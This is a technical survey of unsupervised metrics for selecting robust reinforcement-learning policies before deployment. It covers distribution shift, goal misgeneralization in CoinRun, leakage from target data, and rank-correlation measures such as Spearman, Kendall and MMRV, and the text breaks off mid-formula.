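# Choosing robust reinforcement-learning policies without target-environment results: unsupervised selection metrics and how to validate them

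## Choosing among trained policies before the target environment can be tried

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions from observations is called a policy. Researchers have trained policies to control robot arms, to hold buses at stops so that they stay evenly spaced, and to recommend treatments in intensive care. Most training takes place in simulators or on recorded data because early policies fail often, and their failures there do no damage.

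Training usually produces more than one policy, and can produce dozens. Many may have almost the same score but behave very differently once conditions change. Someone has to choose one, often before any of them can be run in the target environment. The choice must then rest on some other measurement, and the hard part is finding one that ranks the candidates correctly.

### A robot arm in a simulator

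Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a UR7e robot arm with a two-finger gripper. The tasks included pushing a peg into a hole, screwing a leg into a table and fitting a drawer into a dresser. The environment was a physics simulator containing the arm, the table and the parts, and its state was their full physical configuration. The policy received an observation (recent arm states, object positions and its own previous actions) and output an action, which was a small movement of the gripper plus a command to open or close it. The simulator then computed the next state using a rule called the transition dynamics.

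The reward at each step was a sum of five terms. Having the part within tolerance of its goal position and orientation earned 1. Two guidance terms, each with a weight of 0.1, grew as the gripper approached the part and as the part approached its goal. A smoothness term subtracted small amounts for large or jerky motions, and an unsafe or physically invalid state cost 100. The return of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $M$ is what these rewards add up to over an episode, on average:

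$$J(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (at $\gamma = 1$ the sum is the plain total). The average is over starting states and chance events along the way. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a realistic simulator, so people estimate it by running the policy many times and taking the mean. Robotics papers often report a success rate instead, which is the return under a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

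### Where the candidates come from

Trained policies differ partly by chance. A random seed determines the network's initial weights and the random events of training, and two runs that differ only in their seed can have quite different learning curves. Policies from different seeds that perform equally well in simulation may also perform differently on a real robot.

Policies also vary within a single training run. Training saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and the last one may not be the best. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse the current policy was than the best one, as a percentage of the best policy's lead over the run's average. It used seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each and estimated every checkpoint's return from 500 starting states. The median loss was 2% on a lunar-lander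 task, where returns climbed fairly steadily, and 44% on a two-legged walker. Popular software libraries still return the last checkpoint by default.

Policies can also differ in their training settings, such as learning rate, batch size and, for robots, how the simulator varies during training. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) used domain randomization, which changes textures, lighting or physics at random in the hope that reality will look like one more variation. They tried 20 randomization settings with three seeds each, which gave 60 policies for one grasping task. Saving ten checkpoints per run would have given 600. The candidate set is the group of finished policies to choose from, whatever their origin.

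### Baseline, target and the shift between them

The baseline environment is where candidate policies can run freely, usually the simulator they were trained in. The target environment is where the chosen policy will be deployed. Each candidate has a baseline return, which can be estimated by running it, and a target return, which is unknown when the policy is chosen.

Success on the real robot can be higher or lower than in simulation. To run on the real arm, Yin and colleagues trained further policies to imitate the simulator-trained ones from camera images. Success on the peg task rose from 55% in simulation to 85% on the robot, while success on the drawer task fell from 84% to 15%. These results compare different tasks, but the ranking of policies on a single task can also change. This happened in the peg-insertion trials of *Factorized Tactile Representation and Control for Sim-to-Real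 Manipulation* (2026), which compared policies that received different touch information. The policy with the highest simulated success, 70.1%, completed 14 of 30 insertions on hardware, while another completed 19. A third succeeded 64.3% of the time in simulation but 6.7% on hardware, where it did worse than a policy with no touch input.

Any difference between baseline and target is a distribution shift. The term has had several incompatible uses, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, put it in order by asking which piece of the machinery has changed. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product of five factors, for the state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and reward $r$:

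$$p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

A shift is a change in at least one of the mechanisms behind these factors. The first factor is a separate source of shift only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state.

| What changes | Factor | On the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | $p(s_0)$ | The peg lies in a part of the table that training never covered |
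| Observation mechanism | $p(o \mid s)$ | Somebody has moved the camera |
| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s, o)$ | The network runs at lower numerical precision on a cheaper chip |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | The joints have more friction than the simulator assumes |
| Reward mechanism | $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | The job now demands a tighter fit |

Some changes are harder to classify. A repainted table counts as a different starting state because its colour is fixed when the episode begins, whereas a lamp that moves during the episode is part of the dynamics. Noise that corrupts an action after the policy has produced it is also part of the dynamics. If a policy reaches unfamiliar states only because it has learned something new, this scheme does not count that as a shift, because no mechanism has changed.

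Wibowo and colleagues separately record when the change happens. It may happen between training and deployment, during use (as when a gripper wears out), or both. Choosing a finished policy mainly involves anticipating changes before deployment, though a policy that will stay in service for a year will also face changes during use.

Shifts also have a severity, such as the standard deviation of the noise or the percentage change in a mass. Severity scales are not comparable across components, because noise of 0.1 on observations and noise of 0.1 on actions may not be equally strong disturbances.

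Calling a policy "robust" is nearly meaningless without naming the component that changed, because two policies can swap ranks from one component to another. Wibowo and colleagues reorganized published results for several methods of training image-based policies on simulated hand-manipulation tasks. Two of the methods, SGQN and PIE-G, had similar success rates before any shift, about 89% and 86%. Under severe colour changes, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. Under a severe change of camera view, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%.

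### Two meanings of robustness

Even for a fixed shift, "robust" can mean two things. A policy may be robust because its return in the target environment, $J_T$, is high, or because it keeps a large share of its baseline (pre-shift) return, $J_B$. The first definition ranks policies by $J_T$ and the second by $J_T / J_B$.

In the same hand-manipulation results, absolute return and the share of return kept after the shift rank two methods differently. Under mild colour changes, PIE-G fell from 86% to 65% and SRM fell from 67% to 59%, so PIE-G had the higher return even though SRM kept about 88% of its original return against PIE-G's 76%. The figures before the shift are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published learning curves. Each figure is also an average over tasks for a training method, used here as a stand-in for a candidate policy. PIE-G is the better choice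 for deployment because its return after the shift is higher, and SRM kept a larger share largely because it started lower.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn of the same problem with the gap between training and test performance. A model that performs at chance in both training and testing has a gap of zero. They recommend reporting the gap alongside test performance, never instead of it. Ratios also depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding a constant bonus to every episode changes every ratio but not the order of absolute returns, and once returns turn negative the ratio loses its meaning. Some driving policies in Wibowo and colleagues' collection "lost" more than 100% of their return because it became negative.

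The share kept is still useful for some purposes, such as comparing how far performance falls on tasks whose rewards have different units. When all candidates have the same positive baseline return, the two rankings are identical. The distinction matters when the candidates include both strong and weak policies, because a metric that predicts the share kept can then select a weak one.

### Selection metrics

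A selection metric takes a policy and some data and returns a number. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, write it as a scoring function $S(\pi; D)$, where $D$ is a fixed data set that serves for every candidate. Other metrics collect fresh data by running each candidate in the simulator. In both cases selection means taking the candidate with the highest score (or the lowest, if low is good):

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi \in C} S(\pi; D)$$

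with $C$ the candidate set. The score does not have to estimate the target return. It could be a count of jerky movements, or a property of the network's internal activity, so long as it sorts the candidates in roughly the order that the target would (rank correlation measures that agreement, and selection regret measures what a wrong choice costs). Baseline return is itself a selection metric, and the obvious one to beat.

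Unsupervised selection is needed when the candidates cannot all be tried in the target environment, sometimes because robot time is limited. Leibovich and colleagues needed 60 to 75 minutes of robot time to evaluate one grasping policy, so evaluating all 60 of their candidates once would take at least 60 hours. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 robot-learning competition in which entrants had only a few hardware evaluations a day. One of the leading teams submitted the last checkpoint of each run instead of trying to choose the best one. The robots learned from human demonstrations rather than reward, but the teams faced the same selection problem, which Wang and colleagues call open.

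Testing every checkpoint on hardware may also be unsafe, as Kim and colleagues point out. The objection is stronger in medicine, where nobody should try 60 treatment policies on patients to find the best one.

The third obstacle is that the target environment may not exist yet, or its details may be unknown. The final round of the competition was held at a new site, where the lighting, robot configuration, table layout and object positions all differed from the earlier round, even though the organizers introduced no shift on purpose. A company that ships one policy to many customers always faces this obstacle.

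### How much the selector may know about the target

Methods for choosing policies differ most in what information they require from the target environment, and one that does well with a lot of information may be useless to someone who lacks it. These requirements fall into four levels.

With only baseline data, the selector may run the candidates in the simulator any number of times, disturb them, and inspect their networks, but it has nothing from the target. This corresponds to the training setting that Kirk and colleagues survey, which allows neither data from the test environments nor further training in them. Only this level of access still works when the target is unknown.

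The next level adds observations from the target environment, but no rewards. Leibovich and colleagues collected camera images from the real workspace once, without running any candidate policy, and measured how unfamiliar those images were to each policy's network. Their method also uses each policy's score in simulation. It needed only a few dozen images, which are easier to collect on a factory floor than trial results.

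Logged target data with outcomes provide more information, because they record what another decision-maker did in the target environment and how it turned out. Off-policy evaluation methods use such records to estimate a new policy's return. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* applies this approach to robotics because comparing models in the real environment is so expensive. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) applies it to hospital records, and one of its estimators gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have done. For bus control, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) scores candidate policies with a learned estimate of return, fitted to historical journeys on which no holding took place. The recorded runs that Kim and colleagues use provide less information, since each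 is known to have succeeded but has no step-by-step rewards.

Finally, the selector may have a few target trials and must decide how best to use them. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts from estimates based on logged data and uses the similarity between policies to decide which one to try next. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a statistical test that checks the evidence as trials accumulate and can stop early, which reduced evaluation effort by up to 70% compared with fixed-size batches. Evaluating even one policy can use all the available trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) allows 100 real trials to estimate how one policy performs across camera angles, table heights and object positions.

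Selection is called unsupervised here if it uses no returns from the target environment. It can still use reward from the baseline environment, so a metric that divides return under simulated noise by return without noise qualifies. The strict form uses only baseline data, while the looser form can also use target observations without rewards. Logged outcomes are a borderline case because they contain rewards, or at least successes, from the target, but don't show any candidate's own return there. Selection that uses trials in the target environment is not unsupervised.

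Unsupervised reinforcement learning is a way of training policies without external reward, not a method for choosing between trained ones. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), for example, agents practise on goals that the system generates itself.

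## Why baseline return alone does not settle the choice

The simplest way to choose is to run every candidate in the baseline environment and keep the one with the highest return. The argument that this is not enough runs as follows:

1. Candidates often have nearly equal baseline returns.
2. Candidates with nearly equal baseline returns can perform very differently under shift.
3. Nobody has the candidates' target returns at the time of choosing.
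4. So the choice needs further evidence, which in the strict setting has to come from the baseline environment.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about performance under shift, and there is less direct evidence for that claim in reinforcement learning than one might expect.

### Near-ties at the top of the set

Different seeds can end with dramatically different returns (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026, *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*), and checkpoints of a single run can also differ widely. In these cases, baseline return is useful for removing policies that never learned the task. It does not settle the choice when the remaining policies have returns too close to rank.

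Such groups form easily because many tasks have a maximum score, and all policies that reach it tie. Measurement error also makes the other policies hard to rank. A success rate of about 95% estimated from 500 episodes has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a half-point lead could easily be due to chance. Running more episodes reduces the error and takes little time in a fast simulator. But even a real half-point lead matters little if the same candidates can differ by tens of points under a shift.

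### Do tied candidates come apart under shift?

One way to look for hidden differences is to edit the situation in front of several agents and see whether they still act alike. Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with eight algorithms on three Atari games. For each algorithm and game they trained ten agents that differed only in incidental matters such as the random seed. An eleventh agent played the game, and the researchers drew 30 states from its play. They edited each state in dozens of ways (removing a shield in Space Invaders, for example) and sampled the action that each of the ten agents would take. The score for a state $s$ is

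$$R(s) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(A_1, \dots, A_N)}{\log_2 N}$$

where $A_i$ is agent $i$'s distribution over actions and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the distributions coincide and never exceeds $\log_2 N$. If five of ten agents would certainly move left and the other five right, the divergence is one bit and the score is about 0.70, so a respectable-looking score can go with a lot of disagreement.

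The agents with the highest game scores typically agreed less than the middling ones, except in Space Invaders, where an algorithm called Rainbow had both high scores and high agreement. Two of the weakest algorithms produced agents that agreed strongly. Some barely trained agents also agreed, because they all kept repeating the same default action.

This does not fully support the argument, because two agents can dodge a shot in opposite directions and survive equally well. The score also applies to a whole training procedure, so it cannot rank the ten agents it produced.

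Hussing and colleagues tried to remove the disagreement during training. Their method keeps a policy's actions more random wherever its estimates of future reward are uncertain. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it cut the divergence between runs up to a hundredfold and roughly halved the variance in return. Choosing among candidates trained this way would matter less, though they might all share the same weakness.

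Zinebi (2026) reports a larger and more often advertised result from *ARCUS-H*, a test harness that puts finished policies under stress such as sensor noise and disrupted actions. The tests cover 51 combinations of environment and algorithm with ten seeds each, 979,200 episodes in all. *ARCUS-H* combines five measures, including competence and consistency of behaviour, into one stability score, which had a correlation of 0.24 with normalized return in ordinary conditions. Squaring that correlation gives just under 0.058, so return accounts for about 5.7% of the variation in stability, as stated in the text of the *ARCUS-H* announcement. The heading above that text wrongly gives 3.7%.

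The 51 policies span 12 environments, and pooling tasks this way can hide a strong relation within each one. The weak correlation is therefore not strong evidence against using baseline return to choose among policies for a single task. The stability score is also a composite measure rather than the return under shift.

One of the stresses is a corrupted reward signal. The first release of *ARCUS-H* (2026) featured a correlation of 0.14 between return and collapse under reversed reward. As a forum reply pointed out, a frozen policy picks its actions from observations and never receives the reward. Reversing the reward therefore cannot change what the policy does, so the correlation is no evidence about fragile behaviour.

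Zinebi's comparison of SAC and TD3, two algorithms for continuous control, is more useful because someone could face that choice in practice. With the same environments and training budget, SAC policies collapsed in 92.5% of cases under observation noise and TD3 policies in 61.0%. However, the comparison does not hold return fixed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports how agents score on Atari games altered in ways that mostly make them easier. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can locate the ball by watching the paddle. In the altered version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which should make no difference to a player who watches the ball. Earlier work had already found that hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour hurts trained agents.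 Across 17 games, every type of agent scored lower on the altered versions, but by very different amounts. SCoBots, which works with a list of objects, lost about 20%. IMPALA, which learns from pixels with a larger network than its rivals, lost more but still averaged above expert human level. Here too, the agents had different scores on the original games, so the result shows that losses under shift vary widely, but not that they vary among candidates with equal baseline return.

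Language models tuned by reinforcement learning are a closer example. Such a model is a policy that observes a problem and acts by writing an answer. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained five copies of a model on mathematics problems, each copy on a different level of difficulty. The copies scored almost the same on average across all five levels, but their scores on individual levels differed substantially. Copies trained on hard problems transferred well to easy ones, while copies trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. The choice of copy would therefore matter a great deal to a user whose problems turned out to be mostly hard. In this instance, though, splitting the baseline score by difficulty would have revealed the difference without any new kind of test.

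Chen and colleagues also tuned models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets increasingly distant in meaning from those problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain from tuning shrank steadily, from 7.25 percentage points on the nearest set to a loss of 2.5 points on the farthest. A smaller model showed the same pattern. Each set had only 80 problems, so the 2.5-point loss amounts to two problems, and the steady decline is better evidence than the loss on the farthest set.

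Their most quoted figure is a fall from 74.8% to 41.2% when an invented mathematical rule replaced a familiar one in the problems. That comparison includes no untuned model, so it does not show whether tuning contributed to the fall.

The most direct test would take candidate policies for one task that have the same baseline return and measure their returns under shift. None of these experiments did exactly that. The clearest example comes from an image-classification paper that is better known as evidence for the opposite view.

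### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models on standard data sets. They measured each model's accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution and again on data from a shifted one. Accuracies crowd together near 100%, so the researchers stretched both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. On those axes the models fell close to a straight line:

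$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}) + b$$

When $a$ is positive, a model that is better before the shift is better after it. The fit was often nearly perfect, explaining 99.5% of the variation for 1,060 models on a re-collected version of a small-image benchmark and 98.4% for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing the training settings, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line but not off it.

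This objection is serious because candidates for deployment usually differ in those respects. If policies behaved like these classifiers, the policy with the highest baseline return would also perform best in the target environment. Candidates that tied at baseline would also tie in the target, so no further metric would be worth computing.

The same paper reports an exception in a data set of tissue samples from several hospitals, where a classifier has to detect tumours in samples from a hospital not included in its training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation only narrowed it. The linear trend also did not hold for some artificial corruptions, such as random pixel noise. It explained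 only 54% of the variation among models trained from scratch when they were tested on wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) later showed that this order can reverse. On several data sets, models can gain accuracy under shift by losing some on the original distribution. In these cases, choosing by original accuracy misses the models that are most accurate under shift.

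*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one way such a reversal can happen, using handwritten digits whose colour partly predicts their label. Colour is a weaker clue in the test data. When the training labels were clean, models with higher accuracy on data like the training set also had higher accuracy on the test data. When some training labels were wrong and the models were trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, the correlation became negative. Stopping training early made it positive again.

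So the line holds only under particular shifts, though it is strong where it holds. Policies can depart from it for an additional reason, which is that a policy's mistake changes what it observes next and can lead it into states that training never covered. A classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph. The peg-insertion policies whose ranking changed between simulator and robot are a small example. Still, baseline return ranks the candidates almost perfectly under some shifts, and anyone who proposes another metric has to account for them. Agreement-on-the-line, a related regularity, uses unlabelled target data to help judge whether a given shift is one of these.

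### Policies that match in training and part ways afterwards

Experiments with the video game CoinRun show why clever design can improve a metric only so far. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin at random reachable spots. The agents still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

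An agent that runs to the right picks up many coins by accident, so success rates can hide its failure to pursue the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have scored slightly higher only because it dodged monsters and lava better.

Two perfect candidates, one that seeks the coin and one that moves right, could take the same action at every step in the training levels.

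| Environment | Coin-seeker | Right-mover |
|---|---|---|
| Training: coin visible at the right-hand end | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Coin moved off the direct route | Gets the coin | Misses it |
| Coin still at the right-hand end but invisible | Has nothing to seek | Gets the coin |

A metric computed only from undisturbed baseline behaviour must score both candidates equally, because their data are identical. A metric based on inspecting the networks or disturbing the simulator might distinguish them. But it would rank them before anyone knows the target, and the two targets in the table require opposite orders, so the ranking would be wrong for one of them.

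Therefore, no baseline metric can rank these candidates correctly for every target. Using a metric that favors the coin-seeker means assuming that goals will move more often than they disappear from view. That assumption may be very reasonable for a particular robot or game, but the support for it comes from knowledge of the deployment, not from the metric.

The invisible coin may look contrived, although a failing camera could produce something like it. Langosco and colleagues ran another experiment in which the objects were all visible but the right choice was still open. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Nothing in training determined whether the goal was defined by colour or shape, so the agent would suit a buyer who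 wants yellow things but not one who wants lines.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the CoinRun agent was heading for by making the end wall permeable. If it had been seeking the wall, it should have stopped there, but it passed through in all 114 cases. Yet the critic, a second network that the training algorithm uses to estimate future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer about its behaviour, so examining an agent's internal networks may not settle what goal it is pursuing.

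Real policies seldom match perfectly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out what happens when training includes a few levels that separate the goals. Call reaching the coin the true goal and reaching the right-hand end the proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return for the true goal. On all other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly costs nothing. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of training and a fraction $\beta$ of deployment. Their theorem concerns policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best training return:

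$$\alpha \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some such policy falls more than } \beta C \text{ short in deployment}$$

A proxy-follower loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, and $C$ is 0.5, a policy can trail the best one by at most 0.01 in training but by more than 0.5 in deployment. Someone comparing average baseline returns would probably treat the training gap as a tie.

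Scoring candidates separately on the distinguishing levels would show the gap, which is hard to see in the average only because those levels are rare. But someone has to recognize or build such levels first, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that further assumptions may be necessary if none are accessible before deployment.

Their theorem also describes only what can happen, not what usually does. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. A separate paper with a similar title, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere in testing. So if two candidates have the same return on ordinary levels but only one trained with varied coin positions, there may be reason to expect them to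 behave differently when the coin is moved.

### Training history as evidence

Brown and Young (2026) turned this idea into a prediction method in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second training stage with a different goal. After training, they put each agent in mazes containing two objects, usually a pair it had never faced, and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, with 100 episodes for each. The main analysis covered 108 agents with different training histories, and versions trained with distracting objects brought the total to 298.

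The agents' choices were more orderly than their training required. A single score per object, fitted like chess ratings, predicted which object the agents chose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also remained somewhat drawn to a goal from the first stage after training had moved on to a different one.

To predict these preferences from the history alone, Brown and Young represent an agent by ten numbers $w$, one for each colour or shape. The value of an object with features $\phi$ is

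$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

and objects with higher values are more likely choices. The matrix $S$ sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far value spills over from one feature to another. To simulate a training stage, the method adjusts $w$ by gradient ascent until the training goal is valuable enough for the simulated agent to pursue it reliably. The next stage starts from the resulting $w$, which is how an early goal can persist. Brown and Young fitted $S$ and two other settings, 57 parameters altogether, to the preferences of agents they had observed. When they fitted the model only on agents with one training stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two.

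This addresses the coin puzzle. A policy that seeks the coin and one that moves right may act identically in training levels but have different training histories, and those histories can indicate which policy is which before anyone tests them on levels where the coin has been moved.

Predicting an agent's behavior from its training history helps least when the candidates are seeds of one training procedure, which is the most common case. Such seeds share a history apart from chance, so the prediction is the same for all of them. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so their results cannot show how much seeds would differ. They also used only one network design and one type of maze. The method requires observations of other agents' choices in altered mazes, which ordinary baseline data does not include but a simulator can supply. It predicts what an agent will pursue, but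 whether that earns reward still depends on the target environment.

### Letting target results into the metric

Unsupervised selection assumes by definition that target returns are missing, but a team that can run a few safe trials of its leading candidates in the target environment should do so. A researcher testing a metric, unlike the person who will use it, must have target returns to compare the ranking with. The danger is that those returns also influence the metric.

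Suppose a metric measures performance under added noise, and its designer tries 20 noise levels and keeps the one whose ranking best matches the ranking by target return. The designer has now used the target returns to choose the metric, and chance alone can produce a good match. With ten candidates, the rank correlation between two unrelated orderings has a standard deviation of one third, so the best of 20 unrelated and independent metrics will typically reach about 0.6. Variants of one noise test tend to rank candidates similarly, so the inflation would be smaller, but not zero. The designer can leak the same information by deciding, after seeing the target returns, whether a high score is good or bad or which failed candidates to leave out.

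A metric tuned on the returns from one target environment has no use there, because anyone who has those returns can pick the candidate with the highest one. The metric might still work on a new target, but its agreement with the returns used to tune it is poor evidence that it will.

Researchers on image classification faced this problem earlier. DomainBed, a 2020 test suite for classifiers that have to work in unseen domains, treated the rule for choosing among trained models as part of the method under test. It separated out selection with test-domain data, calling it an oracle, because a real user would not have that data. Choosing by accuracy on the training distribution avoids using test-domain data, but under the reversals that Teney and colleagues documented, it rejects the models that perform best in the test domain.

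Leaks are easy to overlook, even in work about flawed evaluation. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues picked each model's best checkpoint by its accuracy on a balanced test set, then compared the models' accuracy on that same set. All five models had the same advantage, so their ranking may well be unaffected, but their accuracies are likely too high.

A designer can tune freely on one group of shifts, fix every detail, and only then look at the results for another group. Brown and Young do this with histories, moving from one training stage to two. For a selection metric, the held-out group has to contain the kind of change expected in deployment. If a noise level is tuned on blurred camera images and confirmed on darker ones, it still hasn't been tested on a heavier payload.

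## What makes a selection metric valid

A selection metric is valid if its ranking of the candidate policies agrees with their ranking by target return closely enough for the intended use. Validity depends on the candidates, the shifts between training and target environments, and how the ranking will be used, so anyone who claims a metric is valid has to specify all three.

How well a metric ranks policies can depend heavily on the type of shift. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, using nine tabletop tasks both in simulators and on a real arm. The researchers changed the look of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects the robot handled. When the wording changed, success in a simulator called VLA-Arena put the five policies in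 their real-world order. When the look of the scene changed, the same simulator's ranking of the same policies had no correlation with the real one. Five policies is a small sample, but two unrelated rankings of five match exactly only once in 120 times. Agreement can also change with the severity of a single shift.

Whether a selection metric is valid depends on its intended use. A metric might be good enough to discard the worst third of the candidates or to draw up a shortlist, but not good enough to pick a single policy for deployment.

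### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Suppose six invented policies have these scores:

| Policy | Baseline return | Metric | Return under a moderate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 | 60 |
| B | 99 | 5 | 82 |
| C | 98 | 1 | 35 |
| D | 97 | 6 | 78 |
| E | 96 | 4 | 70 |
| F | 95 | 2 | 48 |

Their baseline returns are within 5 points of each other, and their returns under the shift are up to 47 points apart. Spearman's rank correlation compares each policy's place in one ranking with its place in the other. With $d_i$ for the difference between the two places and $n$ for the number of policies, and provided that there are no ties,

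$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The metric orders the policies D, B, E, A, F, C, and the shifted returns order them B, D, E, A, F, C. Only B and D differ in rank, by one position each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.94$. For baseline return, the squared differences add up to 28, which gives $\rho = 0.20$. If policies tie, they share an average rank, and $\rho$ is the ordinary linear correlation between the two sets of ranks.

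Kendall's rank correlation counts pairs instead:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Six policies make 15 pairs. The metric orders 14 of them correctly, so $\tau = 13/15 = 0.87$, while baseline return orders nine correctly and six incorrectly, so its $\tau$ is 0.20. Kendall's $\tau$ is easier to interpret than Spearman's coefficient because $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs in the right order, but Spearman's gives more weight to large errors in a policy's rank.

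A metric unrelated to robustness could do this well by luck. Six policies can be ordered in 720 ways, and six of those orders are at least as close to the true order as the metric's. Another six are at least as close to the reversed order, so the exact two-sided p-value is 12/720, or 0.017. This calculation assumes that the researcher chose one metric in advance instead of keeping the best of several.

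The p-value also doesn't account for noise in the shifted returns, which are only estimates when measured on hardware. *Beyond Binary Success* reports that robot evaluations usually use 10 to 60 trials. If the returns in the table were success percentages from 30 trials each, B's return would have a standard error of about 7 points, and its 4-point lead over D could easily be due to chance. The metric's only apparent mistake might therefore come from noise in the returns.

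Noise in the measured returns lowers a metric's rank correlation with them, even if the metric ranks the policies' true returns perfectly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2019) measured this effect on about 2,000 image classifiers. It ranked them by the gap between training and test accuracy, then again after adding random noise to the gaps. Noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points reduced Kendall's correlation between the rankings from 1 to 0.71, and five points reduced it to 0.44. A correlation of 0.6 may therefore be close to the best attainable if the target returns come from only a few trials.

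### Linear correlation and the size of mistakes

Many papers report Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. In the example, the correlation between the metric and the shifted return is 0.96. If D's metric value changes from 6 to 60, the ranking and the chosen policy stay the same, but Pearson's correlation falls to 0.48. This drop makes no practical difference because a selector uses only the order of the scores.

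Linear correlation can also overstate how well a metric selects policies. Adding a seventh policy, G, which barely learned the task and has a baseline return of 5 and a shifted return of 2, raises Pearson's correlation between baseline and shifted return from 0.16 to 0.81. Yet baseline return is no better at choosing among the other six policies, and someone relying on it would still pick A. Spearman's correlation also rises, from 0.20 to 0.50, so using ranks reduces the problem without removing it.

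One metric that Kim and colleagues tested in robot trials, the off-manifold norm, measures how far a policy's predicted actions depart from the actions experts took in similar situations. It correlated moderately with real success, but mainly because it separated the early checkpoints from the rest. It could not distinguish between the later checkpoints, which are usually the ones a team has to choose from.

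When the policies all perform about equally well, small random differences in real success can change Pearson's correlation drastically, as Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. Rank correlations don't solve this, because putting two neighbouring policies in the wrong order lowers the correlation by the same amount whether their returns differ by one point or by forty.

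Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation, which weights each mistake by its size. With $J_i$ for the target return of policy $i$ and $S_i$ for its metric value,

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |J_i - J_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (J_i < J_j)\big]$$

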